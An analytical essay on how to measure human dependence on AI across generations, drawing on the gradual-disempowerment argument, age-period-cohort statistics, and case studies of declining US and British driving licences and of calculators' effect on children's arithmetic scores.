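# Measuring human dependence on AI across generations: what trends in skills, licences, certificates and self-reports can show

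## What a generational indicator of dependence has to show

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. Most writing on the long-run dangers of AI is about deliberate misuse or abrupt loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the concept as an alternative to both that could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden jump in capability.

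A slow loss should leave traces before it is complete, and differences between generations are one place to look for them. Schools, armies and licensing offices keep records that let researchers compare cohorts, which are groups of people born in the same span of years. Such comparisons can help show whether people born in 2005 can do without help what people born in 1975 could do at the same age. If they can't, and AI is the reason, the shortfall might give warning years before it reached the people who run things, but both the shortfall and its cause are hard to establish.

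### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They give more weight to a less visible mechanism, which is that economies, states and cultures depend on human labour and thought and so can't neglect people too badly without damaging themselves. A government that relies on taxes needs citizens who earn, and an army needs soldiers to follow orders, which they might refuse to do. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending, which wages largely fund, has held at around 70%.

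If machines did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and a state that lived on taxing AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The nearest existing example in the paper is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue, keeps the loyalty of the elite and the army by distributing wealth, and depends less on everybody else. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, households would be solvent again, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

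Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each domain to detect the process early. In the economy, they would track labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that humans still create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces, and how much traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

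Nearly all of these indicators measure how much of an activity AI does. AI's share of a country's code and contracts could rise sharply while its citizens remained able to write both. The complexity of legislation comes closest to a measure of human ability, since Kulveit and colleagues offer it as a proxy for whether people can follow the law, but it is still a measure of the text, not of its readers. They list how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence as an open research question.

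David Krueger, one of the co-authors, raises the same difficulty in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. Krueger points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, it would not follow that they had lost power in any important sense, and many would call it a good thing. Krueger cares about whether people still get what they set out to get. An artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, whereas someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results is closer to a curator. A reply to the post gives the piano as the opposite case, because it lets composers do things they almost certainly could not do with the voice alone. Adoption figures would count the use of both tools in the same way.

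Krueger suggests tracking other signs alongside adoption: people become less able to predict what a system will do, report feeling disempowered, or rubber-stamp its decisions. Rubber-stamping can be tested by slipping in cases that the human overseer ought to object to and counting how many get through. Another reply notes a flaw in this test, which is that an overseer may spot an error but not act on it for fear of liability. The fault then lies with the institution rather than with anyone's skill.

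### From using AI to losing influence

Measuring people's skills instead of AI adoption seems to avoid Krueger's objection, but it relies on a long chain of assumptions. It assumes that people use AI and so practise less, and that with less practice they lose the ability to do the task unaided or never gain it. It also assumes that people without that ability can't check what the AI produces or do without it, and that this leaves them with less influence over what happens.

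The step from less practice to less skill has the best evidence. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies of how skills decay without use. The loss was close to zero soon after training and about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size takes an average performer down to roughly the 8th percentile of the original group. Cognitive skills that call for accuracy, the kind used in work that AI takes over, decayed faster than physical skills that call for speed. But the people studied had stopped using their skills altogether, while most AI users still do some of the task themselves. A pupil who uses a chatbot as a tutor may even practise more than before, so the earlier step, from AI use to less practice, needs checking case by case.

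On the step from skill to refusal there is at least a precise way of putting the matter. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system and defines a disempowerment index:

Disempowerment at time *t* = what the person could have attained alone at the start − what the person can expect to attain at time *t*, given the advice

Both terms use the person's original goals as the yardstick, so the index is positive when someone ends up worse off by those goals than if they had never had the adviser. The important factor in the model is the fallback, meaning what people can secure whatever the adviser tells them. Someone with a good fallback loses little by ignoring bad advice, but someone without one may follow it even after seeing that it is bad.

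The last step, from individual ability to influence over society, is the weakest. In the rentier-state argument, citizens lose influence because the government doesn't need them, which could happen even if they were as able as their grandparents. A population could keep all its skills and still be disempowered in Kulveit and colleagues' sense if nobody would pay for those skills. It could also lose a skill entirely without losing influence, as most people have presumably done with the care of horses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for underdeveloping the social domains they claim to add to the debate, a fair criticism of this step.

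*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, distinguishes disempowerment in a particular situation from structural disempowerment, which it describes as more permanent and pervasive. It suggests that competition could connect the two. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, even though their work departs from human values, then more and more of the work that matters will depart from those values too. This is plausible, but a falling test score would be only indirect evidence that it was happening.

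### The dependence gap

The simplest measure of reliance on a tool is the dependence gap, which is aided performance minus unaided performance. Aided performance is how well people do a task with the tool, and unaided performance is how well they do the same task without the tool or any substitute.

Suppose a group scores 70 out of 100 on a test with AI and 60 without, a gap of 10, and some years later the gap is 30. The group may now score 90 with AI and 60 without, in which case the tool has improved and the people are just as capable as before. Or it may score 75 with AI and 45 without, and only the fall from 60 to 45 is a loss of skill. In both cases the group would lose 30 points in an outage, which matters to anyone planning for one. But a report has to publish both scores, because the gap alone doesn't show whether the tool improved or the people lost skill.

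The AI's score when working alone is also useful, because it shows how much the person adds. Suppose the aided score is 90. If the AI alone also scores 90, the person adds nothing; if it scores 70, the person adds 20 points. Neither the aided score nor its gap from the unaided score would show this. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a model of how firms invest in their workers' skill, proposes measuring the AI on tasks it completes with little or no human involvement, and the worker on tasks done alone. The worker's tasks can be ones deliberately withheld from AI, or ones that fall back to the worker because the AI is unavailable or has failed. Withheld tasks are the better source if the firm picks them at random. Tasks the AI failed are likely to be unusually hard, and they get harder as the AI improves, so workers could appear to be losing skill when only their tasks had changed.

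### Losing a skill and never learning it

Unaided scores can fall in two ways that call for different evidence. One is deskilling, the loss of a skill that a person once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as atrophy through sustained disuse, in which each act of delegation may be reasonable but together they erode the skill. The paper ranks deskilling as the most visible of the three harms it discusses, because an assessor can compare a doctor's results with the same doctor's earlier ones. It also ranks deskilling as the easiest to treat in principle, because the doctor can resume practising the skill.

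Non-acquisition is the failure of newcomers to learn a skill that earlier cohorts learned. A trainee who has never read a scan unaided has no earlier score to fall from, so a study that follows individuals over time will not detect the problem. Detecting it requires comparing this year's trainees with trainees at the same stage ten or twenty years ago, on the same task. Such comparisons are a poor way to measure deskilling, however, because it can affect a fifty-year-old as easily as a student.

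Older skills tests can also miss new skills that people develop while using AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models how firms replenish their senior staff, and acknowledges that its model tracks the erosion of an existing skill but not the formation of new ones. A junior employee who delegates routine work to AI may get better at designing systems or judging the tool's output, but a test written in 2005 would not measure that improvement.

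### Why newcomers might give early warning

Cohorts are worth watching because the workforce turns over slowly. If careers last 40 years and a workforce stays the same size, about one worker in forty, or 2.5%, is new each year. Suppose that from now on newcomers arrive with 20% less skill than the people they replace. Average skill falls by 0.5% (2.5% of 20%) in the first year and by 5% after ten years, and it takes 40 years to fall by the full 20%.

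A change of 0.5% a year is very hard to detect. If the standard deviation of scores is a fifth of the average, two surveys of 2,000 workers each, taken a year apart, would differ by about 0.6% from chance alone. In a sample of 200 newcomers, chance would shift the average by about 1.4%, but the true fall is 20%. Testing newcomers would therefore show within a year what surveys of the whole workforce would take three or four years to establish. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, trace the underlying idea to the demographer Norman Ryder, who observed in 1965 that a society can change massively without any individual changing, because some people die and others are born.

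Kulveit and colleagues suggest why the signal might come even earlier. In what they call anticipatory disinvestment, firms stop training for a task and students stop studying it once people expect AI to take it over, before AI can do it. Newcomers' skill would then fall before adoption. Because expectation rather than use would start the decline, an analyst who looked for heavy AI use among the weaker cohort might not find any.

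Newcomers therefore show a change sooner than the average worker does, but they can still lag behind changes in AI. A child who doesn't learn a skill at twelve takes about ten years to reach a first job, and AI tools can change a good deal in that time.

### Age, period and cohort

A difference between generations can have three kinds of source. Age effects come from how old people are, period effects from when somebody measures them, and cohort effects from when they were born. An analyst who wants to separate the three runs into an identity:

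cohort = period − age

Someone aged 20 in 2025 belongs to the 2005 birth cohort. Age, year and birth cohort are tied together in this way, so one cannot change while the other two stay fixed. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, remarks that breaking the link would take a time machine or a technology for ageing people on demand.

The table below is invented. It gives average unaided scores on some task, with birth years in brackets.

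| Age | Tested in 2005 | Tested in 2015 | Tested in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 (1985) | 65 (1995) | 60 (2005) |
| 30 | 75 (1975) | 70 (1985) | 65 (1995) |
| 40 | 80 (1965) | 75 (1975) | 70 (1985) |

A journalist who has only the 2025 column sees scores rising from 60 to 70 with age and may conclude that people improve with experience. A ministry that tests only 20-year-olds has the top row, 70 to 65 to 60, and may conclude that some change over the period is lowering everyone's scores. Following the people born in 1985 along the diagonal gives 70, 70 and 70, which suggests that individuals' scores stay the same and that each cohort starts 5 points lower than the cohort born ten years before. *Trends in dental visiting avoidance due to cost in Australia* explains that in any such table, every column mixes age with cohort, every row mixes period with cohort, and every diagonal mixes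 age with period.

Even all nine cells are not enough to identify a cohort effect. The cohort explanation fits them perfectly, but so does one with no cohort effect, in which people gain 5 points for every ten years of age and some change over the same ten years takes 5 points off everyone. Bell gives an example in which age, period and cohort each add 1 to the outcome. Because cohort equals period minus age, the sum is twice the period. The same data could therefore come from a period effect of 2 alone, or from age and cohort effects of 2 each and no period effect. In general, adding any number to both the age and cohort effects and subtracting it from the period effect fits the data equally well.

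The explanations call for different action. If cohort effects explain the scores, the 20-year-olds of 2025 will still score 60 in 2045, and schools need attention now. If age and period effects explain them, something is lowering everyone's scores at once, and removing it would help 50-year-old workers as much as pupils. As Fosse and Winship note, straight-line forecasts are the same under either explanation, so an accurate forecast is not evidence for the explanation behind it.

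The difficulty of separating age, period and cohort effects applies only to straight-line trends. Bends and sudden breaks can be identified, which helps researchers studying a technology that arrived abruptly, provided they have tests from well before and well after its arrival. Even a clear break needs careful interpretation, because Bell warns that the effects can interact. War, for example, kills mainly young men, so its effect depends on both age and period. The same would be true of a chatbot that arrived in a given year and displaced practice mostly among schoolchildren, and its effect would later look like a cohort effect.

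Outside knowledge can also narrow the possible answers. Suppose separate evidence showed that ten years of experience adds between 0 and 2 points on the task in the table. The cohort effect would then have to lie between −5 and −3 points a decade, which would rule out the explanation without a cohort effect. Fosse and Winship recommend reporting ranges of this kind and stating the assumption explicitly. Bell warns that any statistical package that promises a single answer from the data alone has an assumption hidden inside it.

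### What a score means, and whose score it is

Studies of a ten-word American vocabulary quiz show that the direction of a cohort trend can also depend on what the analysis holds constant. The General Social Survey has given the quiz since 1974 to people born from 1885 onwards. Dorius, Alwin and Pacheco (2016), in *Twentieth Century Intercohort Trends in Verbal Ability in the United States*, found that raw scores rose from cohort to cohort until about 1945 and fell afterwards. Once they held age and schooling constant, scores fell across the whole range of cohorts. Fosse and Winship analysed nearly 24,000 white American-born men aged 30 or over from the same survey, assumed only that vocabulary does not trend downwards with age, and concluded that the cohort trend must be upward. Much of the disagreement probably comes from schooling, which Dorius and colleagues held constant, while Fosse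 and Winship counted it among the ways in which later cohorts had improved. Someone studying AI will face the same choice. If chatbots cut the hours pupils spend writing, an analysis that holds those hours constant will remove the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Ten words are a small sample of anyone's verbal ability, and a cohort that does badly on them may know other words instead. Comparing cohorts therefore requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in each cohort. Dorius and colleagues formally tested whether individual questions had become harder or easier relative to the rest, and found no sign that changes in the test explained the decline. They then measured how often the ten words appeared in a corpus of more than 500 billion words from printed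 books. Differences in exposure to the words accounted for nearly all the variation among people born after 1945.

The two results can both be correct. If all ten words go out of use together, each stays as hard as before relative to the others, and the change appears in the statistics as a decline in ability. A test can therefore pass the standard checks even though its content has become dated. The exposure finding is also uncertain. *Describing and explaining age, period, and cohort trends in Americans’ vocabulary knowledge* (2023) found no apparent effect of obsolete words on the trends and concluded that the effects of more education and less reading had roughly cancelled out.

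That study also found that differences between cohorts tended to last through life, but they don't always. *Testing Persistence of Cohort Effects in the Epidemiology of Suicide* fits a model designed for cohort effects that fade with age. If a new cohort lacks a skill at 20 but learns it by 30, the gap follows that pattern, and it would be a mistake to treat the gap at 20 as permanent.

A composition effect is a change in an average that comes from a change in who is counted. If 100 pupils sit an exam and average 70, and the next year 50 weaker pupils who would once have left school join them and average 55, the overall average drops to 65 though no pupil has got worse. Something similar happened with American college admission tests from the 1960s, when verbal scores fell as the mix of candidates changed. Dorius and colleagues report that most observers still accept that there was also a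 real decline, so researchers who find a composition effect need to measure it and correct for it before they dismiss a trend.

The same four questions apply to any trend offered as a sign of dependence, whether it concerns driving licences, mental arithmetic or confidence in one's own judgement. Does it measure unaided ability, or only a habit, a certificate or an opinion? What else could have caused the change, including prices, rules, the test itself and the mix of people taking it? Is it a leading indicator, which changes before the outcome it is meant to predict, or does it change only afterwards? Would people who lacked the skill have less say over anything that matters? The first three answers can support treating a trend as a sign of dependence even when the answer to the last is no, as is probably the case for many harmless losses of skill.

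## Driving licences: a forty-year decline and its competing explanations

Most American adults need to drive, and those who can't depend on other people to get around. Official counts of licensed drivers by single year of age go back to 1963, so researchers can compare many cohorts. The share of 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 46.2% in 1983 to 24.5% in 2014 and has stayed near a quarter since. The fall came before teenagers had any AI to rely on. Some of those teenagers are now in their thirties, so researchers can check how useful an early warning based on licences would have been.

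The Federal Highway Administration collects counts of licensed drivers from the states and divides them by census estimates of the population at each age. In the table below, the percentages for 1983, 2008 and 2014 come from Sivak and Schoettle's *Recent Decreases in the Proportion of Persons with a Driver's License* (2016), and those for 2024, the latest year available, come from the agency's *Licensed Drivers* (2026).

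| Age | 1983 | 2008 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 46.2% | 31.1% | 24.5% | 26.2% |
| 18 | 80.4% | 65.4% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| 20–24 | 91.8% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 80.9% |
| 25–29 | 95.6% | 86.3% | 85.1% | 89.3% |
| 30–34 | 96.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| 65–69 | 79.2% | 94.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% |

The share of 16-year-olds with a licence fell by 21.7 percentage points between 1983 and 2014, or 47% of its starting level. Fortune (2016) mistakenly reported this as a drop of "47 percentage points", which is more than the starting level. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between ages. In relative terms, the fall at 16 was nearly twice the fall at 18 (47% against 25%), but in percentage points the two were almost equal.

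Licence-holding grew among older people. The Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) attributes the growth among the over-70s to drivers keeping their licences for longer and to more women driving in the cohorts now reaching that age. The total number of licensed drivers reached a record 240 million in 2024, so the total alone does not show the decline among the young.

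### Delay or abandonment

A lower rate at 16 could mean that people learn to drive later, or that they never learn. Following one cohort helps to tell these apart. The next table follows people born around 1992, who were 16 in 2008, and compares them with people who were the same ages in 1983. Its last two rows cover everyone born from about 1990 to 1994.

| Age | Born around 1992 | Same age in 1983 | Gap in points |
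|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31.1% (2008) | 46.2% | 15.1 |
| 19 | 69.3% (2011) | 87.3% | 18.0 |
| 20–24 | 76.7% (2014) | 91.8% | 15.1 |
| 30–34 | 89.7% (2024) | 96.5% | 6.8 |

In 2014, almost a quarter of people in their early twenties had no driving licence. By their early thirties, more than half of the shortfall had gone. A forecast in 2014 that this generation would not drive would therefore have been mostly wrong within ten years.

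The share of people aged 30 to 34 without a licence nearly tripled, from 3.5% in 1983 to 10.3% in 2024. Some of them may still get one later. Among people born from 1980 to 1984, 86.6% had a licence in their early thirties and 91.4% had one ten years later. Immigration also affects the comparison, because the 32-year-olds of 2024 include people who were not in the country at 16. And a count of current licences can't separate people who never learned to drive from people who learned and then let the licence lapse or lost it in court.

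### Errors in the counts

The federal counts of licensed drivers are inaccurate enough to put some of the decline in doubt. Curry, Kim and Pfeiffer (2014), in *Inaccuracy of Federal Highway Administration's licensed driver data*, compared them with New Jersey's own licensing records. Between 2006 and 2012, the share of 17- to 20-year-olds with a licence fell from 77% to 63% in the federal data, but only from 75% to 74% in the state's records. They advised researchers not to use the federal figures. A later check of 11 states for 2013 to 2017 found substantial differences between the two sets of counts in seven states, lasting the whole period for at least one age group. In several cases, the choice of counts changed which age group appeared to have the higher rate of driver deaths.

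The Federal Highway Administration's licence data still appear unreliable. In its tables for 2023, the agency reprinted some 2022 data because of "unresolved data quality concerns". Its state counts for 2024 give Minnesota 88,065 licensed drivers aged 16, 36,436 aged 17, 101,372 aged 18 and 24,482 aged 19, which can't be right. Wisconsin, a state of similar size, has 33,960 aged 16. If Minnesota's true number is close to that, about 25.0% of 16-year-olds nationally had a licence in 2024, not 26.2%. That would remove the apparent rise from 2023, when the rate was 25.2% (Federal Highway Administration, *Distribution of Licensed Drivers*, 2025).

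The series also has a break near its start. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Licensed Drivers, by Sex and Age Group, 1963-2023*, the number of licensed 18-year-olds drops from 3,231,000 in 1983 to 2,823,000 in 1984. The number of licensed 19-year-olds in 1983 was 3,644,000, but the number of licensed 20-year-olds a year later was only 3,481,000. A change in how states counted seems likelier than 163,000 people of that age giving up driving within a year. The population figures behind the 1983 rates would put the rate at 18 at about 75% in 1984, so between five and six points of the 20-point fall at that age happened in a single year. The count at 16 hardly changed, so the series for 16-year-olds is safer to use over this period.

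Surveys that ask people when they got their first licence don't rely on licence counts. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring association, ran one in 2012 and another in 2019. Tefft and Foss (2019), in *Prevalence and Timing of Driver Licensing Among Young Adults, United States, 2019*, report that 54% of respondents in 2012 and 60% in 2019 had a licence before they turned 18. People can misremember, but few are likely to forget whether they got their licence before or after they turned 18. According to *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, the researchers estimated missing answers for only 23 people in 2012, and leaving them out did not change the 54%.

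The share of people with a licence by their eighteenth birthday should lie between the federal rates for 17- and 18-year-olds. In 2012, those rates were 45.6% and 59.0%, according to *Distribution of Licensed Drivers* (2014), and the first survey's figure falls between them. The Federal Highway Administration's *Distribution of Licensed Drivers* (2022) gives almost the same rates for 2020, 44.7% and 58.0%, but the second survey's 60% is above both. The surveys therefore show a partial recovery after 2012 that is mostly absent from the federal data for teenagers. METRO Magazine reported that two decades before the first survey, more than two-thirds of teenagers had a licence by 18. If that figure is comparable, licensing by 18 did decline, but by less than the federal series suggests.

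### Laws, money and telephones

Graduated licensing laws are the most obvious possible explanation. They require new drivers to complete a supervised learner stage and then a period of restrictions, such as limits on night driving, before they get a full licence. States adopted them starting in 1996, and most apply them only to people under 18.

The timing of the decline fits the explanation that licensing laws contributed to it. Between 1998 and 2005, the number of licensed 16-year-olds fell by 27%, from 1.67 million to 1.22 million, while the number of licensed 18-year-olds rose by 1%. The population figures behind *Distribution of Licensed Drivers* (2000) imply that roughly 42% of 16-year-olds were licensed in 1998, and *Distribution of Licensed Drivers* (2006) reports a rate of 29.0% for 2005. More than half of the whole fall at 16 therefore happened in these seven years, at the age the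 laws affected most. Nearly half of the drop in numbers came in 1999, which could reflect a new law or a change in reporting.

Whether a teenager has a licence at 16 depends largely on state law. In 2024, Maryland reported no licensed 16-year-olds and Kentucky reported six, while Iowa had 51,144 licensed drivers under 16. Differences in teenagers' ability could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

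Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2013), in *Timing of Driver's License Acquisition and Reasons for Delay among Young People*, found that relatively few respondents gave graduated licensing laws as their reason for waiting. This is good evidence against the theory that teenagers wait until 18 to escape the restrictions, but only weak evidence against the laws as a cause of delay, because a 16-year-old in a compulsory learner period hasn't decided to wait and might not mention the law when asked. Still, the laws can't directly explain why fewer people in their twenties hold licences.

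Money is a better candidate there. Tefft and Foss found that the timing of a first licence was strongly related to how well off the family was. Among people who had no licence before 18, more than two in five agreed that financial constraints had played a part. The survey doesn't separate the cost of insurance from the cost of lessons or a car, so it can't show which matters most. Most people who had no licence before 18 had got one by the time of the survey. Safe Home Alabama's *Prevalence and Timing of Driver Licensing Among Young Adults*, which reproduces the full breakdown, shows that 28% of 18- to 24-year-olds got a licence at 18 or later and only 8% had neither a licence nor a learner's permit.

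The recession that began at the end of 2007 probably reduced licensing among people in their early twenties, as we would expect if money matters. The rate for ages 20 to 24 fell from 82.0% in 2008 to 76.7% in 2014, then rose to 80.9% in 2024. Tefft and Foss also think the recession and recovery are the likely reason for the six-point rise between their two surveys. At 16, however, about four-fifths of the fall since 1983 had already happened by 2005, and the rate has not returned to its 2008 level, so the recession can explain only a small part of the decline at that age.

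In *Fewer young, but more elderly, have driver's license* (University of Michigan News), Michael Sivak suggested another cause: electronic contact may reduce young people's need to meet in person. This explanation is the closest to the worry about AI, because a technology would be removing a reason to use a skill. Licences at 16 fell fastest in the years when the internet was spreading through American homes, but online contact should have reduced the need to drive at 18 about as much, and the number of licensed 18-year-olds held steady. Online contact may have contributed to the longer, slower decline.

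Ride-hailing cannot have caused the original fall in licensing, because the apps spread across American cities only in the 2010s, when nearly all of the fall had already happened. As the apps grew, the licensing rate stayed flat among 16-year-olds and rose among people in their twenties.

### Comparing generations at the same age

City living and late marriage are harder to judge from licence counts, which record only the holder's age, sex and state. Knittel and Murphy (2019), in *Generational Trends in Vehicle Ownership and Use*, instead used household surveys to test whether Millennials, whom they define as people born from 1980 onwards, have different preferences about cars from Baby Boomers, born from 1946 to 1964. Their main data were the US National Household Travel Surveys of 1990, 1995, 2001, 2009 and 2017, and they repeated the ownership analysis with census data.

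Knittel and Murphy use a regression to estimate how much a household's generation matters to the number of cars it owns. They control for characteristics including income, household size and composition, education, age, sex, race, state, survey year and whether the home is in a city. Millennial households own 0.39 fewer cars than Baby Boomer households before these controls and 0.17 fewer after. But the Boomers in the surveys are much older on average, so they then kept only households headed by someone aged 18 to 37. The gap fell to 0.07 cars before the controls and 0.03 after, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the far larger census sample it was 0.016, which is statistically detectable but negligible in practice.

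Millennials aged 18 to 37 drove about 1,800 fewer miles a year than Boomers did at those ages, but about 600 more after the controls were applied. Knittel and Murphy also paired individual Millennials with Boomers who had similar incomes, education, ages, household sizes, family situations and locations. The Millennials in these pairs drove 2,234 more miles a year, and their households owned slightly more cars. The direction of this result seems more reliable than its size, since the two estimates differ by a factor of almost four. The regression is also sensitive to how it handles age, which moves together with survey year and birth year. Without the age control, Millennials drove 83 fewer miles a year than Boomers instead of 600 more.

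Controlling for marriage and city living hides any difference in car ownership that arises because Millennials make those choices differently. Knittel and Murphy therefore estimated the differences in those choices separately. At the same age, Millennials were about 2 percentage points less likely to have married and 4 points more likely to live in an urban area. An urban household owns about 0.17 fewer cars, so the difference in city living reduces ownership by about 0.006 cars per household. All the life choices together reduce it by 0.012, less than 1% of the average of 1.39.

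This is strong evidence against the idea that a generation has lost interest in cars, but it includes no direct comparison of teenagers, the group with the biggest change in the licence data. The youngest Boomers in the surveys were already 26. Knittel and Murphy also did not look at licences, and they assign each household to the generation of its eldest member, so for car ownership, a 24-year-old living with parents usually counts as part of the parents' generation.

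*How General are Generational Trends in Vehicle Ownership and Use?* (Jarvis, 2022) provides some of the missing evidence, using Britain's National Travel Survey, which has run every year since 1988. Jarvis takes the same approach but counts individuals, including those who live with their parents, and measures licences. In the raw data, 82% of Baby Boomers and 56% of Millennials have a licence, a gap of 26 points. Controlling for age reduces the gap to 15 points, and also controlling for income, work, housing and family reduces it to 10. When Jarvis restricts the comparison to ages 26 to 39, where both generations appear in the data, no significant difference remains in licences, miles or cars.

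So the two papers agree, and their methods differ mainly in coverage. When Jarvis kept only heads of household, as in the American paper, the results barely changed. The gap appears when all ages are included but not when the comparison is limited to ages 26 to 39, which suggests delay, as in the American cohort above. Jarvis admits that the narrower comparison may understate the change because it compares the youngest Boomers with the oldest Millennials.

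According to Forster (2018), in *Generational changes in travel come under DfT's spotlight*, however, the British transport department used the same survey and found that people born more recently had lower rates of licence holding and car access, and lower mileage, than those born before 1955. The two findings probably differ because they compare different ages and cohorts, since Jarvis also finds a 10-point deficit when the youngest adults are included.

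Nobody disputes the fall among British teenagers. In its report on a university study, ETA, a British breakdown and insurance firm, said that 48% of people aged 17 to 20 had a licence in 1992–94 and 29% in 2014. The researchers pointed to lower home ownership, more years in education and a preference for communicating online. Britain had no graduated licensing in that period, yet its fall of 19 points was about as large as the fall among American 18-year-olds over three decades. Graduated licensing laws may have reduced the American figures at age 16, but teenage licensing can clearly fall this far without them.

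Both papers are also of limited use here because they test whether young people *want* to drive less, controlling for income and circumstances. A measure of dependence has to include people who want to drive as much as before but can't afford lessons, so the raw gap matters more than the gap that remains after those controls.

### Permission, skill and lifts

A licence shows that a state allows someone to drive at a given age, but licence counts miss many people who can drive. *Driving Among High School Students* (Shults, Olsen and Williams, 2015) reports that in 2013, 76.3% of American high school students aged 16 or over had driven in the previous 30 days. In the federal counts for 2014, about a quarter of 16-year-olds and 60% of 18-year-olds had a licence. The survey figure is self-reported, and many of the students were presumably driving on learner's permits with an adult beside them,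 but they were still getting practice that licence figures leave out.

Among adults, the error runs the other way, because licence records would not show a loss of skill among licence holders. Passing the test at 17 shows that a person could drive then, but renewing the licence at 40 shows very little about whether someone who has not owned a car for fifteen years could still manage a motorway at night. Average mileage per licensed driver fell from 15,005 in 2005 to 13,735 in 2024, while the number of licensed drivers rose from 201 million to 240 million.

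Licence records also don't show who relies on whom. Jarvis found that members of Generation Z, born from 1997, live in households with 0.22 more cars than Baby Boomers do, probably because so many of them still live with their parents. One unlicensed 19-year-old living with parents may need a lift to get to work, while another, in a city with good buses, may be able to travel without relying on anyone for lifts. Both would appear the same in a licence table, but a travel diary like the British survey's, which records the method of travel for every trip over seven days, could distinguish them.

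## Pocket calculators and arithmetic: a feared loss and what tests recorded

People who expect AI to do little harm to learning often cite calculators as a precedent. Unlike licence records, school mathematics tests directly measure what people can do. The United States has given one to national samples of children since 1973, when few had a calculator, so the results cover the whole period in which calculators spread.

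### From luxury to classroom tool

The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, an American teachers' association, first encouraged schools to use calculators in 1974. A basic one then cost nearly $50, according to *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000). Within a few years, prices had fallen so far that almost every home had a calculator. But in 1982, fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and 36% of high school teachers let pupils use them in mathematics lessons.

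In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) called for calculators "at the earliest grade practicable", according to *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004). Its 1989 standards recommended them from kindergarten to grade 4 and called for less pencil-and-paper computation. A year later the National Research Council urged schools to replace most written drill with calculator work, starting in kindergarten. By 2000, all but two US states had modelled their standards on the NCTM's.

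Critics predicted that children who had not memorised basic facts such as 6 × 7 would depend on calculators. They also feared that children who first met arithmetic by pressing buttons might never understand how numbers work. After American pupils did badly in an international comparison in the 1990s, an article published by the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics noted that many people mainly blamed the use of calculators in elementary schools, and that some Californians wanted to ban them there.

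### Classroom experiments

Researchers had been testing the prediction since the early 1970s. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980) describes the typical study. One or more classes used calculators during lessons, other classes covered the same mathematics without them, and both groups took a test before and after. Many early studies were small and short.

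Two meta-analyses pooled the results. The first began as Hembree's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, which Hembree and Donald Dessart turned into a journal article in 1986. It combined 529 effect sizes from 79 studies conducted between 1969 and 1982. An effect size here is the difference between the calculator group's average score and the control group's, divided by the standard deviation of scores. Hembree analysed tests that allowed calculators separately from tests that did not. Calculators made no significant difference to pupils' grasp of mathematical concepts. Hembree and Dessart found that pupils who had used calculators generally did better at basic skills, except in grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where calculators appeared to do some harm.

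Ellington's thesis, published as an article in 2003, repeated the exercise with 307 effect sizes from 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. When the test allowed calculators, pupils taught with them did significantly better at every grade and ability level. When the test did not allow them, weaker pupils in all grades and average high school pupils still improved, but average pupils up to grade 8 and strong pupils of all ages did neither better nor worse at calculation than the control group.

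Loveless gives the effect sizes for computation alone. In 13 studies that allowed calculators in the test, the average was 0.43, enough to move a median pupil to about the 67th percentile of the control group. In 15 studies that did not allow them, it was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The larger figure could mean that the pupils had become good at using a calculator. Only the smaller one measures how well they computed without one, and it shows no harm or benefit.

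This is decent evidence that using a calculator in class doesn't destroy written arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence about small children. Fewer than a fifth of the studies in Ellington's published analysis covered grade 4 or below, the years in which children learn arithmetic and the only ones in which Hembree and Dessart had seen harm. Ellington advised limiting calculators in the early grades to experimentation and work on concepts. Too few studies tested whether pupils retained their skills to produce a significant result, so the experiments can't show what happened to those pupils as adults. The experiments also compared classes in the same year. If the whole country had begun to teach less arithmetic, both groups would have been weaker than their parents, and comparing the two groups would not have revealed the decline.

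### Fifty years of the national test

The long-term trend assessment, part of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), is a paper test that compares children with earlier cohorts at the same age. Scores range from 0 to 500. The averages below come from *Average National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) mathematics scale score*, a table by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs the assessment.

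| Age | 1973 | 1982 | 1990 | 1999 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 219 | 219 | 230 | 232 | 244 |
| 13 | 266 | 269 | 270 | 276 | 285 |
| 17 | 304 | 298 | 305 | 308 | 306 |

Scores for the two younger groups rose for three decades while calculators went from rare to standard equipment. The 1973 figures are estimates because that year's test shared too few questions with later tests, but the trend is much the same when measured from 1978.

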